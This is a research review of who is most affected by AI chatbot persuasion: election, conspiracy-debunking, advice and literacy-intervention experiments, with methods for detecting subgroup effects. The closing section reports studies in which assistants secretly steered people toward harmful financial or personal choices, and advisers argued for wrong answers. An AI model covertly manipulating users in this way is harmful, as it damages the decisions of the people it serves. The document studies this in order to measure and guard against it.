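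A partial dependence plot shows how the predicted effect changes as one trait varies. Lin and colleagues drew theirs by holding every other trait at its median, so the plot describes a hypothetical person who is typical in every other respect. The people with the largest effects may be unusual in several respects at once. The plot also can't show that the trait causes the difference. If people who trust AI more also tend to be younger or use chatbots more often, a rising line for trust could partly reflect age or chatbot use, and raising someone's trust might not make them easier to persuade.

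### Testing the predictions on other people

A random forest will predict different effects for different people even when the true effect is the same for everyone. Chernozhukov and colleagues showed this with 1,000 simulated observations in which the treatment had no effect. A forest trained on half of them still produced groups with apparently different effects.

Their solution is to train the model on a random half of the participants and test its predictions on the other half. Without changing the model, they use it to predict effects for the second half, sort these people into groups from the smallest predicted effect to the largest, and compare treated people with controls inside each group. The actual effects will rise from group to group if the predictions are informative, and will be about the same if they are noise. Because a single split could be lucky, or researchers could keep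 trying splits until they found one they liked, Chernozhukov and colleagues repeat the procedure over many random splits and report the median result, with a stricter threshold for significance.

Sverdrup and colleagues used a similar test to study how much high combat stress raised the risk of post-traumatic stress disorder in 2,542 US soldiers. They trained a forest on 60% of the soldiers and tested it on the rest. In the quarter with the smallest predicted effects, the actual effect was close to zero. In the fifth with the largest predicted effects, it was about 11 percentage points above the average, with a standard error of about 5. For smaller groups with even larger predicted effects, the estimates were too uncertain to rule out an average effect. The test sample had about 1,000 soldiers, so its top 1% was about ten people. A method like this can confirm that a fifth of the sample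 is more affected, but it reveals little about the most affected 1%.

A calibration test uses all the predictions at once to measure how closely differences in predicted effects match differences in actual effects. Each person's prediction comes only from trees that were built without that person's data. A coefficient of 1 means that a predicted gap of 10 points corresponds to an actual gap of 10 points on average, and a coefficient of 0 means that the predictions are useless. *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* (Athey and Wager, 2019) reports a coefficient of 0.32 with a standard error of 0.31 for simulated data based on an experiment with 10,391 students in 76 US schools, which is compatible with both useless and nearly accurate predictions.

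One trait, the average mindset in a school before the experiment, accounted for 24% of the splits in the same forest. Athey and Wager tested this trait separately and found a difference in effects (P = 0.003). They took the result seriously mainly because the organisers had named the trait in advance. They warn that a null result from a general test does not mean effects are the same for everyone. Imai and Li (2022), in *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning*, likewise note that these methods can miss real differences when there are many traits and few participants.

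A poorly designed test can find differences between people that don't exist. One simple test splits people at the median predicted effect and compares the two halves, without setting aside a separate test sample. *testing with grf*, a note on Coppock's website, tried this on simulated experiments with 1,000 people and the same effect on everyone, and found far too many false positives. Athey and Wager also found strong but spurious evidence of differences when they ignored which school each student attended, because the forest had fitted the quirks of individual schools. The evidence disappeared when they tested the predictions on schools left out of the forest's training data. Issues in persuasion experiments play a similar role to schools, so predictions should also hold up on issues left out of the training data.

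### How to read "no significant moderation"

A significance test of a moderator checks whether the data are compatible with no difference between groups. In a small study, they usually are, whether or not the groups really differ. The confidence interval is more useful because it gives the range of differences compatible with the data.

In the Polish experiment, Lin and colleagues tested whether a chatbot supporting Rafał Trzaskowski made his supporters more likely to vote. It raised their stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points on average. In the supplement, Lin and colleagues describe this effect as not significantly different among people who were already more likely to vote. But the estimated difference was −7.2 points for each standard deviation of initial likelihood. Its interval, from −14.9 to 0.4, includes zero, but most of it covers differences larger than the average effect. The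 best estimate was therefore that people whose initial likelihood was one standard deviation below average gained nearly 12 points. A ceiling effect would produce this pattern, since at least half of these supporters started at 100%.

An interval can also be narrow in points but wide compared with the effect. In the US experiment, the share of participants who said they would vote for Kamala Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after talking with a pro-Harris chatbot. The difference in this effect between Harris and Trump supporters was −0.2 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 1.7. This rules out a gap of 5 points, but one group could still have moved nearly three times as far as the other.

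The upper end of the confidence interval limits how common large effects could be in a subgroup. Suppose a study finds no significant difference between the most isolated 5% of participants and everyone else, with an interval from −2 to 2 points. The isolated group's average effect is then unlikely to be more than 2 points higher than everyone else's. But if one isolated person in 30 moved 60 points further than they otherwise would have, the group's average would rise by 2 points, so the null result can't rule that out.

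## Subgroup results from large experiments on political views

The clearest subgroup difference in the large experiments is between people who initially disagree with the chatbot's position and everyone else. Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 points across all participants and 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed. In the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 points overall and 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed.

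An average of 26.1 points means some of these opponents moved a long way. Nobody can move more than 100 points, so if only 7 in 100 had moved by more than 20 points, the average could have been at most 25.6. The share who moved that far is probably much higher than 7 in 100. The average is imprecise, though, because it comes from only part of the 500 conversations.

Whether a person disagrees with the chatbot depends on the position it argues for, so disagreement is not a lasting trait. Most conversations in the experiments used a pool of 697 policy positions, some left-leaning and some right-leaning, and almost everyone would start out opposed to some of them.

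### How much of the gap is a ceiling effect

Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to persuade everyone, including by strengthening the views of people who already agreed. But a supporter who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points, so the smaller effect among supporters is partly a ceiling effect.

To estimate roughly how large that part is, suppose a third of participants start out opposed, spread evenly between 0 and 50, and the rest are spread evenly between 50 and 100. The average for all participants is then 58, close to the 60 or so that the supplement's results imply for people who had no persuasive conversation.

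| How the chatbot moves people | Initial opponents | Everyone else | All participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 15.2 points each, stopping at 100 | 15.2 | 12.9 | 13.7 |
| By 22.6% of the distance to 100 | 16.9 | 5.6 | 9.4 |
| Reported effects, if a third were opponents | 15.2 | 6.5 | 9.4 |

If the chatbot moves everyone by the same number of points, except those who reach the end of the scale first, the average effect is 13.7 points. The end of the scale then explains only about a quarter of the gap between 15.2 and 9.4 in this example. If everyone instead moves the same fraction of the distance to 100, opponents move three times as far as everyone else, which is more than enough to explain the gap.

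If everyone gives the chatbot's evidence the same weight, the weighted-average version of the Bayesian account predicts that each person will move the same fraction of the distance from their starting view to the view the evidence supports. Opponents, who start further away, can therefore move many more points than supporters even if they are no more trusting or suggestible.

A regression from the second study fits this pattern. Among people who talked with the two Llama models before any extra persuasion training, the average final answer was about:

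19.6 + 0.79 × pretest

This is the same as moving 21% of the way towards 93. But extreme first answers tend to become more moderate when people answer again, even without a chatbot. The regression left out the control group, so some of the 21% may come from this tendency.

Supporters may also move less because they have already heard the chatbot's arguments. That would be a real difference in how much they learned from the conversation, but we can't tell from the published averages whether they learned less or just had little room left to move on the scale.

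### Traits that researchers measured but did not compare

Before the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about several traits considered important in theories of persuasion. Participants rated the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" from 0 to 100. They also answered two quiz questions about Parliament and said how confident they were in their view of the issue and how important it was to them. The researchers recorded age, gender, education, party and ideology, but did not ask about loneliness or social contact.

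They used these answers to personalise some conversations and to choose training examples. None of the 170 tables in the supplement compares the chatbots' effects on people with different traits.

This is unfortunate because no other experiment described here would allow as precise a comparison. The standard errors imply that final answers varied by about 15.5 points around the values predicted from the pretest. Even with the small control group, the three studies together could probably detect a difference of about 1 point between the most trusting fifth of participants and everyone else.

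That figure is slightly optimistic because it treats every response as coming from a different person. Only 42,357 different people took part, and the published total of 76,977 participants counts them once for each study they joined.

The quiz is a cruder measure than the trust rating. It has two questions, on how many members Parliament has and how often voters elect them, each with four possible answers. Someone who guesses on both has a 44% chance of getting at least one right. The quiz also measures knowledge of Parliament, while the theories mostly concern knowledge of the issue under discussion.

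In a check reported in the supplement, Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted their sample to match the UK census on age, sex and education, and the estimated effects barely changed. For example, if people over 65 made up 5% of the sample but 20% of the population, and the chatbots moved them 6 points less than everyone else, reweighting would lower the average effect by about 0.9 points. The small change therefore makes large differences by age less likely, but reweighting would not reveal such differences if the sample's ages already matched the population's.

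### Trust in AI in Canada, age in Poland

In the supplement to *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues used exploratory causal forests to search for moderators. In Canada, trust in AI ranked first among 19 traits, and people who trusted AI more had larger predicted effects. In Poland, age ranked first among 18 traits, and older people had smaller predicted effects.

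Trust in AI was also on the Polish list, but not first. Younger people may trust AI more, so the two findings could still have a common cause. They could also be partly due to chance.

The forest analysis of the Canadian experiment used only the roughly 766 participants who talked with the standard version of the chatbot. A sample of that size could reliably detect a gap of about 7 points between a more trusting half and a less trusting half. Lin and colleagues estimated the effects on people held out of the forest's training data, which is good practice but leaves a smaller sample. If they held out half, the smallest gap they could reliably detect would be about 10 points, as large as the average effect.

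That average effect is the 10-point gap between people who talked with a chatbot supporting Pierre Poilievre and people who talked with one supporting Mark Carney. It is not a comparison with people who had no persuasive conversation, so a larger effect among trusting people could mean that both chatbots moved them further, or that only one did.

Neither list of traits included a test of political knowledge. The closest substitutes were interest in politics, political involvement and education, and none of them ranked first in either country. The lists also had no measure of isolation or close substitute for one.

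Lin and colleagues also show that effects varied by policy issue in both countries. But each participant chose the issue that mattered most to them, so this variation may partly reflect differences between the people who chose each issue.

Randomly changing how much people trust a chatbot gives better evidence that trust matters. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about a misconception they held on economic policy. Some first read a short message indicating that the model was biased against their party. Compared with a neutral message, this warning reduced how much the chatbot corrected the misconception by 28% and lowered trust in AI.

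Age and familiarity with AI can't explain this result, because the researchers assigned the message at random. But the message was about partisan bias, so it may have made people suspicious of this chatbot's motives without changing how they would respond to advice about a pension or a medicine. Most of the correction also remained when people saw the message.

A 28% reduction is a rough guide to the size of difference to look for. If the more trusting half of Canadian voters moved 2.8 points further than the less trusting half, with an average effect of 10 points, reliably detecting the gap would take about 5,200 people, nearly seven times as many as the Canadian forest analysis used.

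### Prior views when chatbots argue for both sides

In the election experiments, the chatbots' effects seemed to depend little on voters' prior preferences. In Canada, the gap between the two chatbots' effects grew by 1.1 points for each standard deviation of support for Poilievre, with an interval from −1.5 to 3.7.

The design can produce this result even if prior views matter a great deal. A Carney supporter has little room to move towards Carney and a lot of room to move towards Poilievre, and the reverse is true of a Poilievre supporter. The gap between the two chatbots could therefore be 10 points in both groups, even if each chatbot mainly moved the other candidate's supporters. Lin and colleagues conclude that a similar pattern occurred in the US experiment, where the chatbots changed candidate preferences mostly among the other side's supporters.

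Their experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise some psychedelics shows the effect of prior views more directly. They divided 501 people by their initial position. Chatbots argued against the views of people at either extreme, and the researchers compared these people with a control group. People in the middle talked with a chatbot that argued for either a yes or a no vote. The outcome was support for the measure on a scale from 0 to 100.

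| Initial view | People | Comparison | Effect on support | 95% interval | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly opposed | 99 | Chatbot arguing for yes, against control | +14.8 | 6.0 to 23.7 | 12.4 |
| In the middle | 193 | Chatbot arguing for yes, against chatbot arguing for no | +22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 | 8.1 |
| Strongly in favour | 209 | Chatbot arguing for no, against control | −5.6 | −8.9 to −2.3 | 4.7 |

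The middle group's effect combines the effects of two chatbots that moved people in opposite directions, so it looks the largest. If the two effects were equal in size, each chatbot moved people by about 11 points.

Strong opponents moved 14.8 points, while strong supporters moved 5.6. A ceiling effect can't explain this difference, because both groups had room to move across almost the whole scale. The difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is clearer for a related question about attitudes to legalising psychedelics, on which opponents moved 17.2 points and supporters moved 5.1.

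The two groups heard different arguments, and the case for legalisation may have been stronger or less familiar, so the result doesn't show that opponents of legalisation are easier to persuade. To separate the effect of the audience from the effect of the argument, researchers would have to compare how each group responded to the same case.

The experiment included only 99 strong opponents, too few to give useful results for the older, less informed or more isolated people among them. If a third of the 99 reported high trust in AI, that subgroup would have about 16 people who used the chatbot and 16 controls.

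### People who already say they will vote

Ceiling effects are easiest to see in the US turnout results. Before the conversation, at least half of each candidate's supporters said they were 100% likely to vote. The table shows how much more likely supporters said they were to vote after talking with a chatbot that supported their candidate than after talking with one that supported the opponent.

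| Voters | Below 100% before the conversation | At 100% before the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters | +4.0 points | +0.8 points |
| Harris supporters | +5.2 points | +0.5 points |

The overall effect was about 2 points for both candidates' supporters, but it was roughly twice as large among people who started below 100% and so had room to move. This analysis was exploratory, and the intervals for that group are wide, from 1.2 to 6.9 points for Trump supporters and from 2.3 to 8.0 for Harris supporters.

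The Canadian figures look similar but are weaker evidence. Carney supporters who initially put their likelihood of voting below 100% raised it by 5.4 points after talking with the pro-Carney chatbot, while those who started at 100% lowered it by 1.2 points. Some of this change would have happened without the chatbot, because people who first give an unusually low answer tend to give a higher one later, and people at 100% can only stay there or fall.

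Comparing the two chatbots removes this drift and gives an effect of 0.5 points for Carney supporters as a whole, with an interval from −1.7 to 2.7. Lin and colleagues attribute the falls among Polish voters who started at 100% to the same kind of drift.

### Personalisation as an indirect test

Researchers can look for differences between people without comparing subgroups, by tailoring the message to each person. If people respond to different arguments, a chatbot given information about its audience should be more persuasive than one without it.

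Hackenburg and colleagues tried this in three ways. In the first study, they gave some models the participant's initial answer and the reasons for it. Later, they trained models on conversations that included this information and nine other details, such as age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. They also trained a separate model that used the same details to choose the most persuasive of 12 or 20 draft replies.

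Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and no version of it added more than 1 point. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that people differ little in how they respond to different messages, and say the result challenges theories that assume these differences are large.

Other researchers put more weight on personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues count a randomised trial by Salvi and colleagues among the work that emphasises the power and danger of personalisation. The Polish experiment tested its effect by including an arm without it. The gap between the two chatbots was 9.9 points in the standard version and an estimated 1.6 points smaller without personalisation. The interval for that difference runs from 6.0 points smaller to 2.9 points larger, so personalisation could have had no effect or accounted for more than half of the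 gap.

Personalisation did make a difference to intended turnout for one candidate. The standard, personalised pro-Trzaskowski chatbot raised his supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points. Without personalisation, the effect was 5.2 points lower, which removed it entirely. The pro-Nawrocki chatbot had no clear effect on his supporters' stated likelihood of voting even with personalisation, so the result may be specific to one campaign.

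#### What tailoring cannot detect

A small gain from tailoring is evidence against only one kind of heterogeneity. Suppose the effect of message *m* on person *i* is:

effect(i, m) = a(i) + b(m) + c(i, m)

Here *a* is how easily the person is persuaded by anything, *b* is how strong the message is in general, and *c* is how well the message matches the person. Tailoring means choosing the message with the largest *b* + *c* for each person. A person's *a* is the same for every message, so it doesn't affect the choice or the gain from tailoring.

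Two imaginary populations show what this means in practice. Both have an average effect of 3 points when everyone gets the same message.

| Population | Facts for everyone | Stories for everyone | Best message for each person | Gain from tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 move 60 points whatever they hear; the rest never move | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Half move 6 points for facts only; half move 6 points for stories only | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

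Tailoring doubles the effect in the population where nobody moves more than 6 points, but adds nothing in the population where a few people move 60. An experiment on personalisation would therefore not detect the people who worry researchers most, those who might believe almost anything a chatbot tells them. A small gain from tailoring implies that people differ little in which messages work on them, but not that they differ little in how far they move in general.

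The test could miss some effects even of matching messages to people. The chatbots without personal details could still adapt to what participants wrote, so the 0.43 points measure only the extra benefit of having the details in advance. The model that chose between draft replies could not switch from one persuasion strategy to another, which limited how much it could tailor its replies. No chatbot can tailor its arguments to a trait such as loneliness without some information about that trait.

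Another result from the same experiments does suggest that matching strategies to people matters little. One set of instructions described all the persuasion strategies and let the model choose how to mix them. These instructions were 1.37 points more persuasive than the basic instruction, compared with 2.29 points for telling the model to use facts and evidence with everyone. If different people needed very different strategies, the flexible instructions should have worked better, unless the models were poor at working out what each person needed.

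#### Learning from the people who moved most

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to imitate conversations followed by unusually large changes. They predicted each person's final answer from the pretest, the issue and personal traits, including political knowledge and trust in AI. They then selected the quarter of conversations in which final answers were furthest above the prediction.

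Training the models to imitate the conversations with unexpectedly large changes in people's views made them only 0.26 points more persuasive, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.69. If the chatbots' wording had caused most of those changes, copying it should have helped more. The changes may have depended mainly on the people, some of whom would have changed their views a lot in any conversation. Many may also have been random variation in how people answer survey questions. But the training method may have failed to capture what made the conversations persuasive, so this result is only weak evidence that the wording didn't cause most of the large changes.

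Repeated conversations with the same people would be a better test, because someone with a high value of *a* should move unusually far on every issue. Researchers would need to check that controls did not show the same pattern, because some people's survey answers are less stable than others'.

Hackenburg and colleagues have some data on repeated conversations with the same people, since participants could have two conversations in the first study and many joined more than one study. They do not report a comparison across each person's conversations. The experiments in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) would also allow this comparison, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people, or nearly three each on average. But the main results compare AI with champion debaters, professional canvassers and other human persuaders, rather than different kinds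 of listeners with each other. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* also sets out to compare persuaders, in this case AI models.

### Gender in AI phone calls

A telephone experiment published in *PNAS* in late 2026 compared listeners. Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University and colleagues recruited about 4,300 American adults (Dolan, 2026, *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*). Each participant talked with an AI caller about spending on either national defence or aid to the poor.

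The method builds on work by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), who suggested using language models much as psychologists use well-trained actors in laboratory experiments. The model can change one feature of an argument while keeping its tone, style and format the same. In the phone calls, the researchers randomly varied whether the voice sounded male or female but gave the model the same instructions either way.

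The Russian newspaper report *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (Век, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI argued against participants' positions in calls lasting two to three minutes. On average, participants moved towards the AI's position, and they moved further on defence than on aid to the poor.

Women were more open to changing their minds than men. The researchers had balanced the experimental groups by gender and party, so men and women should have received a similar mix of topics and voices. But the researchers could not assign gender at random. As Век notes, the difference is an association and does not show that gender itself made people easier to persuade. Women and men may have differed in how strongly they held their views or how much they knew about the budget.

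With a sample of 4,300 people, the smallest gap between men and women that the experiment could detect would be about 3 points, assuming that half served as controls and that answers varied as much as in the UK or Canadian experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues recorded gender for a much larger sample, so they could check whether the difference also appears in text conversations. Lin and colleagues included gender in both of their forests, but it did not rank first in either.

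*The Sound of Persuasion*, a study abstract, reports that the voice's gender made no overall difference to persuasion, but that female voices were less persuasive when they argued for positions that conflict with gender stereotypes. The second finding came from an exploratory analysis and concerns differences between callers, so it does not show which listeners are easiest to persuade.

### Attitudes and actions

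All these subgroup results concern what people say they think or intend to do. The people whose attitudes change most may not be the most likely to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between chatbots' effects on attitudes and their effects on petition signing.

Nobody can observe an individual effect, so a correlation like this has to compare averages, for instance across issues or versions of a chatbot. It is a reason not to assume that a large effect on a subgroup's attitudes comes with a large effect on its behaviour, but it doesn't prove that attitudes and actions are unrelated within each person.

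People's starting attitudes may affect attitude change and petition signing differently. A supporter at 90 on an attitude scale has little room to move but may need only a reminder or a link to sign. A strong opponent could move 30 points and still refuse. A study that measured susceptibility only by attitude change would record a large effect for the opponent and might miss the supporter who signed.

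## Subgroup results from experiments on factual beliefs and advice

When a question has a correct answer, researchers can check whether the people whose answers change most are moving towards the truth or away from it. This matters when looking for vulnerable people, because someone who gives up a false belief after hearing good evidence shows a large individual effect but hasn't been harmed.

### Trust in AI and conspiracy beliefs

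The most precise result on trust in AI comes from experiments in which a chatbot tries to argue people out of a conspiracy theory. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two new experiments with 2,193 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. A language model turned the explanation into a single statement, and the participant rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis included only people who rated their statement 50 or higher.

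In the second experiment, the persuasion group talked with a chatbot that argued against their belief, while the control group talked with one about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points in the persuasion group and 1.4 points in the control group.

Before the conversation, participants also rated how much they trusted new AI technologies, using the same statement as Hackenburg and colleagues but a scale from 1 to 7. Costello and colleagues combined their second experiment with the two original debunking experiments, which had asked the same question, for a total sample of 2,594. The chatbot reduced belief by a further 2.13 points for each additional point of trust, with an interval from 1.09 to 3.16.

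This analysis was exploratory, but it is much stronger evidence than the Canadian result that pointed in the same direction. The sample was more than three times as large, each experiment had a control group without persuasion, and the slope did not differ detectably between the three experiments. Judging by the width of the interval, the combined data could reliably detect a slope of about 1.5 points.

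### Why the trust result is a gradient

Among people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average, the conversation still reduced belief by 10.7 points. If a standard deviation is about 1.5 points on the trust scale, the slope implies an effect of about 14 points for people with average trust and 17 points for those one standard deviation above average. The more trusting group would then move about 1.6 times as far as the less trusting one.

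The average effect is too large to have come from a vulnerable minority of highly trusting people while nearly everyone else barely moved. If the average drop is 14 points and only the most trusting tenth of participants moved, they would have to drop by an average of 140 points on a 100-point scale. If only the most trusting fifth moved, they would have to drop by an average of 70 points, from a typical starting belief of about 81 to about 11.

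The analysis fitted a straight line, so it would hide a sudden jump at the very top of the trust scale. People with the same level of trust may also have reacted very differently. In the second experiment, 23% of people who started above the midpoint finished below it after the persuasive conversation, compared with 1.5% of the control group. A slope of 2 points per step of trust is far too small to identify those people in advance.

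It is also unclear whether the slope would be the same for a chatbot that argues for something false. In these experiments, people who trusted AI more ended up with more accurate beliefs.

Costello and colleagues tested several other traits only in the second experiment. Its comparison with the control group involved 539 people, enough to reliably detect a change of about 4 points in the effect for each standard deviation of a trait. Age made no clear difference. The estimated effect was 0.8 points smaller for someone 28 years older, with an interval from 6.5 points smaller to 4.9 points larger.

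The closest measure of isolation was a question about whether friends and family agreed with the conspiracy theory. The effect was 1.8 points smaller for each standard deviation increase in agreement, with an interval from 4.8 points smaller to 1.2 points larger. Someone whose friends all reject the theory may still have plenty of friends, so this result is weak evidence about loneliness.

In one experiment, women moved 8.3 points further than men (P = 0.003), but the other three experiments that used the same method found no difference. The phone-call experiment in which women were more open to changing their minds needs the same kind of replication.

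### General trust and trust in one chatbot

Someone can distrust AI in general but rely on a particular chatbot that has been right before. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much a track record matters. Participants in their four experiments answered 30 questions about physics, logic, probability and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which argued for the answer the researchers had assigned it.

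In the third experiment, the adviser was either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all four. In the fifth conversation, it argued against a correct answer that participants had given with an average confidence of 95%. The table shows how often it changed participants' minds, among the roughly 200 students who had full conversations.

| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
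|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

When students received feedback, they followed a consistently right adviser 46 percentage points more often than a consistently wrong one, but without feedback they followed both about equally often. In the fourth experiment, which recruited adults online, the AI adviser persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation. Because most of them relied on the AI before it had a track record, differences in general trust are hard to detect.

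Persuasion can also fall sharply while general trust stays the same. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed political issues with a chatbot that argued for one side. Some first read a short warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced attitude change by 48% (interval 37% to 60%).

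Trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100 relative to the control group, which is within the margin of error. If trust and persuasion were related as they were in the conspiracy experiments, a drop that small would reduce persuasion by about 0.1 points, but the actual reduction was about 2 points. The warning about partisan bias that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested did lower trust in AI, but it reduced persuasion by less.

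In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues told some participants that the AI would try to change their minds. The effect was 1.8 points smaller than the usual 10.9, but the interval runs from 6.1 points smaller to 2.5 points larger, so the warning could have halved the effect or done nothing. Orchinik and Rand point out that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs than for political attitudes.

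### Confidence, expertise and effort

In all four experiments by Jones and colleagues, people were easier to persuade when they were less sure of their answer. The difference was larger among people who had started with the correct answer. Their predicted chance of being persuaded fell from 82% at a confidence of 50% to 60% at a confidence of 90%. Among people who had started with the wrong answer, it fell only from 83% to 77%.

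The weighted-average version of the Bayesian account predicts that confident people will change their beliefs less, but it doesn't predict this asymmetry unless the confident people who were right also had better reasons. Confidence, like disagreement with a chatbot's position, is specific to a question, so the same student can be sure about gravity and unsure about coin tosses.

The students in the first three experiments also filled in the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, a questionnaire covering ten traits that earlier research had linked to being easily persuaded. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the full scale were 3.9 percentage points more likely to adopt the adviser's answer, and their confidence shifted 3.0 points further towards it.

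Most of this came from need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on it were 3.9 percentage points less likely to adopt the adviser's answer, and their confidence shifted 3.6 points less. Of the ten traits, only this one was still significantly linked to persuasion after a correction for multiple tests, and only for the shift in confidence.

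These differences are small. Conversations persuaded 84% of students in the first two experiments and 42% in the third, so even a student two standard deviations below average in need for cognition would be only about 8 percentage points more likely than average to be persuaded. The experiments also had no control conversations, so questionnaire scores may partly reflect how readily people change their answers for any reason.

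Participants who rated their own expertise in physics, logic or probability more highly were no harder to persuade. In probability, they were slightly easier to persuade (P = 0.036), but this could easily be chance, given three separate tests.

The design may have hidden some of the benefit of expertise. Self-ratings were a weak guide to knowledge, as each step up the scale was associated with an increase of less than 2 percentage points in the chance of answering correctly. The researchers also chose each participant's discussion questions based on that participant's confidence, so self-described experts and novices discussed questions they felt similarly confident about. Experts would normally have the advantage of being confident more often.

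Another possible explanation, from Jones and colleagues, is that resisting a fluent, detailed argument takes effort, and knowledge helps only if people make that effort. One of their questions asked which is smoother, a billiard ball or a model of the Earth scaled down to match it. The AI repeatedly got the scaled height of Mount Everest wrong, in one case giving about 0.15 millimetres when the right figure is about 0.04. Anyone with school physics could catch the mistake, but only by redoing the calculation. In terms of the elaboration likelihood model, expertise provides the ability to think carefully and need for cognition provides the motivation.

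Costello and colleagues found an apparently opposite result for a related trait, actively open-minded thinking (a willingness to revise beliefs in response to evidence). In one of the original debunking experiments, people who scored one standard deviation higher on this trait moved 3.7 points further (interval 1.0 to 6.5).

The two results are consistent if careful thinkers respond mainly to the quality of arguments, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts. The debunking chatbot gave people evidence against dubious beliefs, while the advisers in the reasoning experiments often defended wrong answers. A proper test would measure both traits in the same people and compare true claims with false ones.

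Participants filled in both questionnaires after the conversations, so persuasion could have affected their responses. A student who had just been talked out of a correct answer might describe herself as easily led. The risk is probably smaller for open-minded thinking, because participants filled in that questionnaire about 12 days later and the persuasion and control groups had almost identical scores.

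### Conflicting results on AI literacy

Results from three experiments conflict on whether people who know more about AI resist its influence better. Each experiment asked participants to rate their own AI literacy, meaning their knowledge of AI and ability to use it.

In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang describe an experiment with 407 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier, where experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. They decided whether to approve this budget, talked with a chatbot that argued the experts were exaggerating, and then decided again. Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

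People who rated their AI literacy higher were more likely to follow the chatbot's argument and end up rejecting the budget. For someone who had first approved it, the coefficient implies that the probability of rejecting it rose by roughly 9 percentage points with each standard deviation of literacy. Yet these people did not lose significantly more confidence in the experts, and they rated the chatbot as less competent.

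Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried to raise AI literacy in *Train Yourself as an LLM*. Half of their 274 American participants spent about 15 minutes acting as a language model in training, for instance by predicting the next word. The other half watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then interacted with a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without giving a specific cause, or recommended a hotel. No one gave or spent real money.

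The role-play reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%, with an interval from 4% to 65%. It also raised self-rated literacy by about 4 points on a scale from 10 to 70. But neither people with higher literacy ratings nor people with lower trust in AI were less likely to be persuaded.

Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, had 813 people in China talk with a chatbot about genetically modified food. Among the 556 who saw such food as risky, attitudes became more favourable by an extra 2.8 points out of 100 for each step up a seven-point scale of self-reported AI knowledge. The shift was 3.6 points smaller for each step up in self-reported experience of using AI.

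Differences in starting attitudes could explain both findings. People who claimed more AI knowledge began with less favourable attitudes, so they had more room to move, while people with more AI experience began with more favourable ones. Some of the change may also have occurred because extreme answers usually drift towards the middle, which the researchers could not measure because every group talked to the AI.

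#### How far the results really disagree

The results of Yazan and colleagues and Fan and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Both report standardised coefficients, which give the number of standard deviations the outcome changes for each standard deviation of literacy. The coefficient was 0.18 in the flood experiment and −0.04 in the role-play experiment. With only 274 people, the interval around the lower figure runs from about −0.26 to 0.18. Only the flood result is significant, but the difference between the two could be due to chance.

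Self-ratings are also a poor measure of what people know. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the self-ratings in their study may partly reflect confidence, and they cite earlier research in which people who scored lower on an objective test of AI literacy were more receptive to AI. Knowledge might lead people to check a chatbot's argument, while confidence might make them think they would notice errors without checking. If a self-rating mixes the two, people who rate themselves higher could be either more or less easily persuaded.

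The difference between self-rated and tested literacy can't explain why the three experiments disagree, because all three used self-ratings. Being receptive to AI also doesn't mean being easily persuaded by it. Someone may be happy to use a chatbot for email and still argue with it about vaccines. Giving the same people both a literacy test and a self-rating before a persuasive conversation would be more informative.

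The randomised results suggest that knowing a chatbot may have been set up to persuade matters more than general AI literacy. An engineer could score full marks on an AI literacy test without ever considering whose interests a chatbot serves. Orchinik and Rand's warning was a few sentences long and did not explain how models are trained. The role-play included examples of persuasive and manipulative messages.

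The warning and role-play results are both average effects. A warning that halves the average effect could work equally well for everyone, or it could protect people who were already fairly sceptical and do nothing for the most persuadable.

### Chatbots with hidden aims

Two further studies come closer to harmful persuasion. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to make hypothetical decisions about purchases or personal problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants talked with either a neutral assistant or one that secretly tried to steer them towards a harmful option.

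In the financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option about 60% of the time with the manipulative assistants. The rate with the neutral assistant was 28% according to the results section and 36% according to the abstract.

People with lower self-esteem made more harmful switches in the financial decisions (P = 0.03). Unemployed people (P = 0.08) and people with higher trust in AI (P = 0.09) may also have made more, but the evidence was weaker. In the personal decisions, people who put more weight on social norms chose better (P = 0.008), and trust in AI was not notably associated with people's choices.

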